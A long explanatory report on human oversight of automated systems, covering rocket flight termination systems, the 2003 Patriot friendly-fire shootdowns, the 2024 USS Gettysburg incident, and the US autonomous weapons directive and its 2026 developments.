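SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. According to Musk, the charges took too long to rupture the tanks, and the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord, particularly for high altitudes. He thought denser air had helped tear the rocket apart as it fell. O'Callaghan found no official public account of what had gone wrong with the charges, so Musk's remarks are the main evidence for the cause.

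The software's speed helped little here, because almost all the delay came after the decision. If a rocket's engines were still moving its impact point at 2 kilometres per second, a 40-second delay would carry that point 80 kilometres past the limit. Starship was over the Gulf of Mexico, and the pieces fell into the water. Peter Beck, head of the launch company Rocket Lab, called the episode "your worst nightmare", because the same failure soon after lift-off could have endangered thousands of spectators.

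If Musk is right, every detonator worked, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. SpaceX would have needed evidence that the charges could break open tanks of that size and strength in thin air.

SpaceX's investigation listed 63 corrective actions covering the whole flight, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. The FAA required the company to complete the ones that directly affected public safety before launching again. SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the system. On the second flight, in November 2023, the onboard system activated the charges after detecting that the upper stage had broken a rule, and the stage broke up. This one success is encouraging but is weak evidence that the system's reliability is 0.999.

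### What is lost without the officer

An automatic system reacts within milliseconds, according to Hall, and keeps working where the ground cannot track the rocket or reach it by radio. It also removes one cause of needless destruction, which is lost contact with the ground. On the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, in May 2017, the ground lost contact after four minutes, and a safety officer destroyed the rocket at an altitude of 224 kilometres. Rocket Lab traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment, whose data an onboard system would not have needed.

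Monteith told O'Callaghan that onboard systems also allow routes that the position of the ground stations had hindered, such as south from Cape Canaveral. Configuring the ground equipment for a different rocket often took 72 hours, according to Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel who now advises launch sites. He doubts that SpaceX could launch once or twice a week without the automatic system. The system can also monitor several boosters returning to land at the same time. Most of these claims come from people who introduced the technology or work in the launch business, but the shorter delay and the independence from radio follow from the design.

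The best argument for keeping an officer is that a person can react to a failure that nobody foresaw. Ranges with human officers usually have a rule that lets the officer destroy a rocket that is "obviously erratic". The FAA calls this an important precaution against unforeseen failures, but does not let operators count on it in a safety analysis, because nobody can define exactly when a rocket has broken the rule. It prefers measurable signs such as the rate of rotation. Different faults often make a rocket move in similar ways, so these signs will also reveal many unforeseen failures, but probably not all of them.

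An automatic safety system can also fail because its rules are wrong. In January 2018 an Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou. It still delivered its satellites to orbit, though not the planned one. The FAA cites the flight as an example of a launch on an incorrect course, which usually results from a software input error. It argues that such a rocket may be working properly and should continue if the risk along its new path is acceptable. But if the same wrong course were entered in both the guidance computer and the safety rules, the safety system would treat it as correct. An officer with a map might notice the error, but it is safer to have separate teams prepare and check the two sets of data before the launch.

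US rules allow part of a termination system to be on the ground, so an operator could keep an officer who could also destroy the rocket. The officer could act if the onboard rules missed a failure. But the operator would again need a radio link and ground equipment, and someone could again destroy a healthy rocket by mistake.

### Giving a crew time to escape

If people are on board, they need time to get away before the charges fire. The FAA's guidance allows intentional delays, in hardware or software, so that part of the vehicle can escape first.

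Suppose a rocket's engines have shut down and an escape motor accelerates the capsule away at 30 m/s². The capsule is 15 metres ahead of the rocket after one second and 135 metres ahead after three. If the engines keep running and the rocket follows at 20 m/s², the lead after three seconds is only 45 metres. Shutting down the engines first therefore helps the crew. It also protects people on the ground, because the impact point almost stops moving once the thrust ends.

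The two aims conflict if the engines cannot be shut down, as with solid-fuel boosters, which normally burn until their fuel runs out. If the impact point is moving at 2 kilometres per second, it travels 6 kilometres during a three-second delay. The rules require the limits to account for that delay, so the system must begin the escape 6 kilometres before the point at which it would have to destroy an uncrewed rocket. A wider margin gives the crew longer to get away but makes the system more likely to abort a flight that could have recovered.

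In some crewed vehicles, a pilot carries out the abort. This brings back the human delay that the onboard system removed, so the limits must also allow for the time the pilot takes to complete the abort after deciding on it or receiving the order.

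## Patriot air defence and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

A rocket's onboard safety system only has to calculate where its own rocket is heading, but an air defence crew must also work out what an approaching object is and whose it is. The crew may kill an allied pilot if it fires wrongly, or let a missile hit a barracks or a port if it wrongly holds fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three people.

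### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, and 18 countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS. A typical battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits.

The radar tracks an object, and software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed. The crew combines this evidence with other information, such as reports from other radars, and applies its rules of engagement.

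In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight, but this gives them little extra time to decide. An interceptor that averages 1 kilometre per second reaches an aircraft 15 kilometres away in 15 seconds.

These descriptions come from *Patriot Wars* (2017), a memoir and analysis by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He thinks the main defect of automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works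 at lower altitudes, among aircraft that may be friendly. Early studies in which Hawley took part found its rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore told crews not to use automatic mode when Patriot entered service in the 1980s.

Ballistic missiles changed that. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, because the engagements were too fast and complex for operators to control each step. (US weapons policy makes an exemption for some defences against time-critical attacks.)

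The time a crew has to decide can be estimated for a hypothetical missile fired from 150 kilometres away. Without air resistance, it would land after about 175 seconds on the path that needs the least launch speed. Suppose the radar needs 60 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach the missile and must do so at least 20 seconds before impact. The crew then has 175 − 60 − 30 − 20 = 65 seconds to check the track and decide. If the radar detects the missile 30 seconds later, the crew has only 35 seconds. The crew may also have to deal with several missiles at once.

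### The Tornado

At 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming straight towards the battery. The crew fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres) and killed both men on board.

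The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry, which shared information with a parallel US Army investigation. The Patriot software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, because its designers had based the definition on the many types available around the world. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched that definition. The Board thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on the known threat in Iraq.

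An IFF reply would have prevented the error, but the Tornado did not send one. The ground crew had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The crew could not follow the procedures for flying without IFF because they did not know it had failed.

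The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have helped only if the fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment had left Mode 1 working. A total loss of power would have disabled both modes.

Information from other units might have made up for the missing reply, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its only contact with battalion headquarters was by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The aircraft had followed the published return procedure, but the procedure did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

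The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but nothing in their training or rules encouraged them to wait.

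Published accounts leave the firing mode unclear. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode". In the Ministry's summary, "autonomous" means that the battery was operating without a full connection to its headquarters, not necessarily that it fired by itself. The summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not name the mode. Hawley, however, blames both 2003 shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. An operator may have authorised the shot or only failed to stop it.

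### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, people again had to approve firing, but the action that counted as approval also looked like routine preparation.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, not to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired at once. Hawley writes that the director either did not know about the mode or forgot about it under pressure.

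The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it. A PAC-3 switches on its own seeker as it nears its target's expected position. This one's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby, and the missile killed the pilot.

If Hawley is right, the software tracked a missile that did not exist, whereas in the Tornado case it mistook the aircraft for a missile. An IFF reply from the F/A-18 might then not have helped unless somebody had connected it with the false track. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, says instead that the system classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The Board's full report is classified, and the Board warns in its public summary that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

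The last chance to prevent the launch came before the order to make the launchers ready. After that, the only option was to abort the missile in flight. A US Army board of inquiry decided that there had been enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board gives the missile's flight time or describes what the displays showed second by second, so it is hard to judge whether anyone could have aborted the missile.

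The order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but commanders had a reason to avoid that mode. Hawley writes that ballistic missile engagements need more automation than it provides. A better compromise would have been for the system to prepare the shot automatically but fire only on an explicit command.

### A veto the crew could not use

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had given its crews a veto without the skill or information to use it, and he writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

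By his account, the Army left the 1991 war overconfident in Patriot and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Training emphasised set drills over problem-solving, so crews could carry out a procedure but were poorly prepared for cases it did not cover. Crews had also learned to trust the system without question, which made automation bias likely. US rules required "positive human control" of the weapon, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

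The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly matched to the war in Iraq. Over 30 days, crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A battery could be "very much alone", although officials tended to assume that air defence systems routinely shared their data.

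Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war. Because the paper was written eleven years before the war, it is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards, though the story comes from Hawley himself. He concedes that his field is good at predicting kinds of error but very weak at predicting when or how often they will occur.

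His diagnosis fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. Knowledge of the system was decisive in the F/A-18 case, because a tactical director who had the mode firmly in mind would have phrased the order differently. For the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the shortage of information was at least as serious a problem. Even a veteran might have fired at what appeared to be a missile heading straight for the battery, with no IFF reply and hardly any contact with headquarters.

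Hawley is pessimistic even about better training. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who mostly watches, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still supports automatic mode against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because a crew that distrusted the system and intervened too often could be overwhelmed.

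### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the quickest change was to take the firing decision away from Patriot crews. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the units, barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Approval was often too slow for ballistic missiles, and Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No battery fired again during the invasion, and by luck no more ballistic missiles arrived. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

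The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. It began to include incidents like those of 2003 in its training and taught operators to question how the system had classified a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But the Army had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of errors as in 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

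Recent strain on the Patriot force may make it harder for crews to build up experience. Trevithick (2025), in *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, reports that the Army plans four new Patriot battalions to relieve what it calls its "most stressed force element". The new units should eventually ease the workload, but the Army must first find and train crews for them.

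British commanders recommended that every aircraft confirm after take-off, by an exchange of signals, that its IFF works, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. If such a check had revealed the fault, the Tornado's crew could have followed the procedures for a failed IFF or turned back. Neither measure would have reduced the minute that the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire.

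### Would a person in charge have done better?

On the night of 21 December 2024, the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire on two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that his team believed were anti-ship cruise missiles. The jets were over the Red Sea, returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The two crew members of one jet saw the ship's missile turn towards them, ejected before it exploded, and survived. The other jet's crew took evasive action, and a second missile missed them by about 100 feet (30 metres). The ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

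The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The timeline below combines Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Times are in UTC.

| When | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Group training | A planned 10-day exercise with the carrier group shrank to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships |
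| The previous 45 days | Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven |
| The previous weeks | Link 16, the data network between ships and jets, had regular outages; IFF faults went largely unaddressed |
| Planning for that night's air strikes | Gettysburg took no part, and its team did not understand when the jets would return |
| About 6 pm to 9 pm | Link 16 was down |
| As the jets returned | The watch changed; a helicopter landing reduced the ship's radar coverage; the ship's IFF and a radar aircraft's radar malfunctioned |
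| 11:25 to 11:26 pm | Gettysburg fired two missiles |
| The next five minutes | A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire |

The ship's team believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets therefore appeared on its screens as "unknown", and the team took them for missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at Navy ships.

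The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team failed to correct it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that nobody challenged the captain strongly enough. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

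The role of the equipment is less clear. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown but also lists the radar and IFF malfunctions among its causes. It adds that the Navy later spent $55 million to correct faults in Aegis, the ship's weapon system. Perhaps the investigators held that the equipment problems did not excuse the decision, since the captain could have doubted what the screens showed. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the published version.

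The Gettysburg case shows that requiring a human decision to fire does not always prevent the kind of mistake made in 2003. The captain, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, lacked a reliable IFF reply and a shared picture of the airspace. But the investigators evidently thought that a prudent captain would have held fire in the same situation, so the case does not show that people are no better than automatic fire. At 11:25 pm, a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed that its displays marked a supposed missile as friendly. That information could have prevented at least the second shot if it had reached the captain in time. A person in charge is most useful when they have information that the machine lacks and enough time to use it.

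Three US Air Force F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 add little to the comparison, because none of the accounts cited here attributes the losses to a Patriot battery or an automatic launch. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, and all six crew members survived (JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*). The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three sources familiar with early findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at them, but Reuters could not verify the report (Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*). In September, the US Congressional Research Service listed the losses as friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).

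### The cost of holding fire

NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* reports that an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in a Kuwaiti port the day before the F-15Es went down. It is unclear whether anyone had a chance to shoot the drone down, but the attack shows what defenders fear could happen if they hesitate.

The earlier threshold formula gives a rough way to compare the two errors. Suppose that firing at a friendly jet would kill its crew of two, that an interceptor always stops a real missile, and that only deaths count:

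| Expected deaths if a real missile gets through | Fire if the chance that it is real exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (near-empty desert) | 95% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

Radar can often predict where a ballistic missile will land, so a crew can ignore one that is heading for empty ground. The predicted impact point therefore matters almost as much as the missile's identity.

By this measure, the 2003 record does not show that automatic fire at ballistic missiles was a mistake. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, with eight successful interceptions and one probable success. None of the nine did any damage. Patriot also engaged a false missile track, which led to the loss of the F/A-18, so nine of its ten engagements of apparent ballistic missiles were against real ones. But the Board mentions no attack by an anti-radiation missile, and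 the only engagement of a supposed one that it describes destroyed the Tornado. It was therefore hard to justify being equally ready to fire at both kinds of target.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting before deciding whether to fire. A crew with a minute to spare can use some of it to ask headquarters about friendly aircraft, if the radio works and somebody answers. A 20-second call does little harm if the crew still has time to fire afterwards.

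Patriot's success in 2003 is disputed. *Patriots hold your applause* (2003) cites the analyst Victoria Samson, who argued that the ballistic missiles it faced were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991. The Defense Science Board acknowledged the argument but replied that the missiles were fairly demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted high up in case they carried chemical weapons. Samson also wrote that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. If the radar failed to detect them, greater readiness to fire would not have helped.

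### How often Patriot gets it wrong

Two wrongful shootdowns can look frequent or rare, depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Wrongful shootdowns in 2003 |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements (nine real missiles and two aircraft) | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 1 in 20,500 |
| Millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft | 1 in a million, or rarer |

All three figures are compatible because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. If the system mistakes one sortie in 20,500 for an attack, it will report two false attacks in 41,000 sorties, alongside nine real ones. At the same error rate, in a war with as many missiles but ten times as many friendly sorties, most apparent attacks would be false. An error rate of one aircraft in 10,000, which would sound reassuring in a test, would have produced about four false attacks in this war.

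None of these figures is a reliable forecast. If the 11 engagements were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of wrongful ones would be about 2% to 52%. They were not independent, because commanders changed the procedures after the Tornado was shot down, and the F/A-18 was shot down under the new procedures. The count also omits near misses. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of several in 1991, when no friendly aircraft was shot down.

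The Gettysburg case also cannot provide a human error rate to compare with Patriot's. Houthi forces had tried to engage Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, but that figure does not measure how often captains had to judge an uncertain track or how often they correctly held fire. A fair comparison would need crews and software to judge the same ambiguous tracks with the same information and time, including the many cases in which nobody fired.

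## What US weapons policy requires of an operator

The Pentagon first issued a policy on weapons that can choose their own targets in 2012, nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is an internal order, not a law. It binds everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses such weapons, but it does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. Much of it is written like an engineering specification, though it contains almost no numbers.

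### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once someone has activated them:

| Category | What the weapon does after activation | Closest form of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Approval |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, but an operator can intervene and end an engagement | Veto |
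| Other autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator | Advance limits |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets by itself, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. Even a missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when its seeker switches on.

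The same hardware can fall into different categories depending on how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, so the drone is semi-autonomous in practice.

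The boundary is least clear when the operator selects a group. Under the directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new version (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

Just Security describes a case that the definition doesn't settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. At 30 km/h, each tank could be 10 kilometres from where it was last seen. The swarm may therefore have to search more than 300 square kilometres and work out which tanks belonged to the formation, which is hard to distinguish from selecting targets.

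### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design leave its commander and its operator room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. The words "human in the loop" do not appear in the text, and Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional. On his reading, an accountable person must make an informed decision before the use of force, but can make it before the weapon has found a target.

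Horowitz's main example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode if more threats approach than a person can track. Horowitz counts both the commander's decision to use Phalanx to defend the ship and the operator's decision to switch modes as human judgements.

Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where radio contact is impossible. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, after which nobody can overrule it. Horowitz compares this with today's radar-guided missiles and says that the only difference is a smarter seeker. The comparison holds if the operator has particular aircraft in mind, but if a better seeker lets the operator launch without knowing what aircraft are there, the decision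 to launch involves less judgement than it does with today's missiles.

Horowitz is more cautious about other uses. He thinks it is easier to show that software can recognise enemy ships or planes than to show that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. He also expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight, because it would face such varied situations and targets.

The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that its standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate level" is or who will determine it. Senior officials must decide this for weapons that go through the review described below, which partly answers the second objection. The first is harder to dismiss. For nuclear weapons, US policy in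 2022 promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions, so the government can adopt a stricter rule when it wants to.

### What the design must provide

Several of the directive's duties affect whether an operator can stop or redirect a weapon:

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | The weapon completes engagements within limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator | The maximum for either limit |
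| Limits it cannot meet | It ends the engagement or obtains new input from the operator before continuing | How it detects the problem, and how long it may wait for an answer |
| Display | It shows the system's status, and which actions fall to the operator and which to the system | How quickly an operator must be able to understand it |
| Controls | Trained operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | How long deactivation may take |
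| Tampering | Protection matches the possible consequences of interference | The minimum protection |
| Testing | Tests are realistic and include an enemy who adapts | The pass mark |

The 2012 version limited only the duration of an engagement. A later version also limited its area, and Scharre concludes from this that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that operates without limits on time and area.

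Commanders have to choose the time and area limits together. Suppose a survey finds no civilian vehicles within 10 kilometres of the area where a weapon will search. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h could reach the area in 10 minutes, so the survey supports a 10-minute time limit, not a one-hour limit. A weapon that stayed within a commander's one-hour limit would still satisfy this clause, because the clause refers to the commander's intentions. Separate duties would require the commander to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

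The requirement for a clear display addresses the kind of confusion over modes that led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. But a clear display also has to be quick to read, because an operator with ten seconds to act cannot use an explanation that takes thirty to read.

Protecting a weapon against tampering can make it harder to override quickly. If a weapon accepts a stop command by radio, an enemy who can forge the command can disable the weapon. Encryption makes forgery harder, but an operator with an outdated code may then be unable to stop a weapon that is attacking the wrong target. The directive leaves designers to balance these risks.

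The directive also defines what counts as minimising failures. Designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission, so they need not minimise risk by building one that never fires. This definition covers both of the errors described earlier but gives neither a weight. The rules for factory machines and rockets set numerical reliability requirements for stop functions, whereas the directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

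After a weapon enters service, the military must retest it when its software changes, watch for changes in its surroundings that require more tests, and be able to reprogram it quickly. Under the 2023 version of the policy, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, whereas the 2012 version required the military to "ensure" that it did.

Monitoring may be weak in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey does not measure compliance with the directive, because it concerned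 a separate 2021 memo on responsible AI, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

### When communications fail

In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, it must not attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version omits this explicit rule.

The directive's definitions retain part of the rule. A weapon that is meant to choose new targets after losing its communications link is not semi-autonomous, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies. The directive also requires designers to account for jamming and degraded communications, among other causes of failure.

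The old rule was easier to test because an engineer could cut the link and check whether the weapon chose a new target. Under the current directive, the correct behavior depends on the weapon's category. An autonomous weapon may continue without contact as long as it stays within its limits. If it cannot, it must either end the engagement or ask the operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement.

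### The senior review

The directive does not ban any kind of weapon, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it bans some. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before entry into service.

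The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, stays within its limits, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and has passed a legal review. An approved weapon needs a new review if a change to its algorithms, targets, mission or surroundings takes it outside the original approval.

Four uses are exempt:

| Exempt use | Main conditions |
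|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which the weapon is intended to act autonomously |
| Supervised defence of staffed bases and crewed platforms | Only equipment as targets; local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Only equipment as targets; the vehicle or vessel is on an operational deployment |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks | Only equipment as targets |

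Exempt weapons still have to pass the directive's tests and a legal review, and the Pentagon must document why an exemption applies.

A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one. Suppose a missile comes within range of a ship's defences every 2 seconds, an operator needs 8 seconds to check each one, and the ship must fire within 30 seconds of a missile coming into range. An operator who checks the missiles in order approves the shot at the fourth with 4 seconds to spare, but is 2 seconds too late for the fifth and later still for each one after that.

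This is a good reason not to require approval for every shot, but it does not explain why the weapon should skip the senior review, which takes place long before anyone attacks the ship. Horowitz's reason is that such defences have existed for decades and the ordinary checks are enough to make them safe. That is a fair argument for Phalanx, but a weaker one for a new system that uses machine learning to recognise targets, which gets the same exemption if it is used for the same purpose. Long service does not prove that a system is safe either, since Patriot had been in use for about two decades before it shot down two allied aircraft.

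### Do the limits make up for it?

The conditions on supervised defence are meant to keep the exemption narrow. The weapon may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people, which would rule out a gun that automatically shoots at soldiers approaching a base. The condition protects people inside equipment much less. Scharre lists aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets, so it would not have protected the crews who died in 2003.

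The defence must also be local and respond to an attempted attack. These conditions rule out a weapon that searches a region for enemy aircraft to attack. But they depend on the system or its operator correctly recognising an attack, and that recognition failed in 2003.

The third safeguard is supervision. By definition, the operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets an unspecified time limit, which may be impossible to meet. If an interceptor reaches an allied jet in 15 seconds, the operator has that long to notice the error, understand it and send an abort command. On a strict reading, a weapon that moves too fast for this isn't operator-supervised and cannot use the exemption. On a looser reading, the operator only has to be able to prevent a second wrongful shot. The directive does not specify which reading is right. The looser one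 fits existing defences better, but it allows the first aircraft to be lost.

The 2023 version also widened the exemptions. Two of its revisions are more significant than the "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" Horowitz described at a briefing reported by Breaking Defense. Previously, according to Scharre, a supervised weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The weapon can now defend a base from another location over a network, so a stop command may depend on a communications link.

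The other change extended the exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The directive sets fewer conditions for these than for crewed ones, since it does not limit the exemption to local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. This is odd, because losing an uncrewed boat costs money but kills no one aboard. By the earlier threshold formula, a defender should therefore need stronger evidence before firing to protect the boat than to protect a crewed ship.

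The deputy secretary of defense can waive the required review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 wording appeared to require three senior officials to request a waiver together, but now any one of four officials can request it.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new principles for choosing targets but did not publish them. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The document describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in the terms used here is a move from approval to veto. The document also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

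The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The passage about future systems shows that the military is considering weapons for which nobody would approve individual attacks. That passage does not authorise any particular weapon, and the directive's rules on review still apply.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe current practice, depending on what counts as AI and as a critical decision, but the directive does not require it. A year earlier, Horowitz had complained that senior leaders sometimes refer to a human-in-the-loop rule that does not exist.

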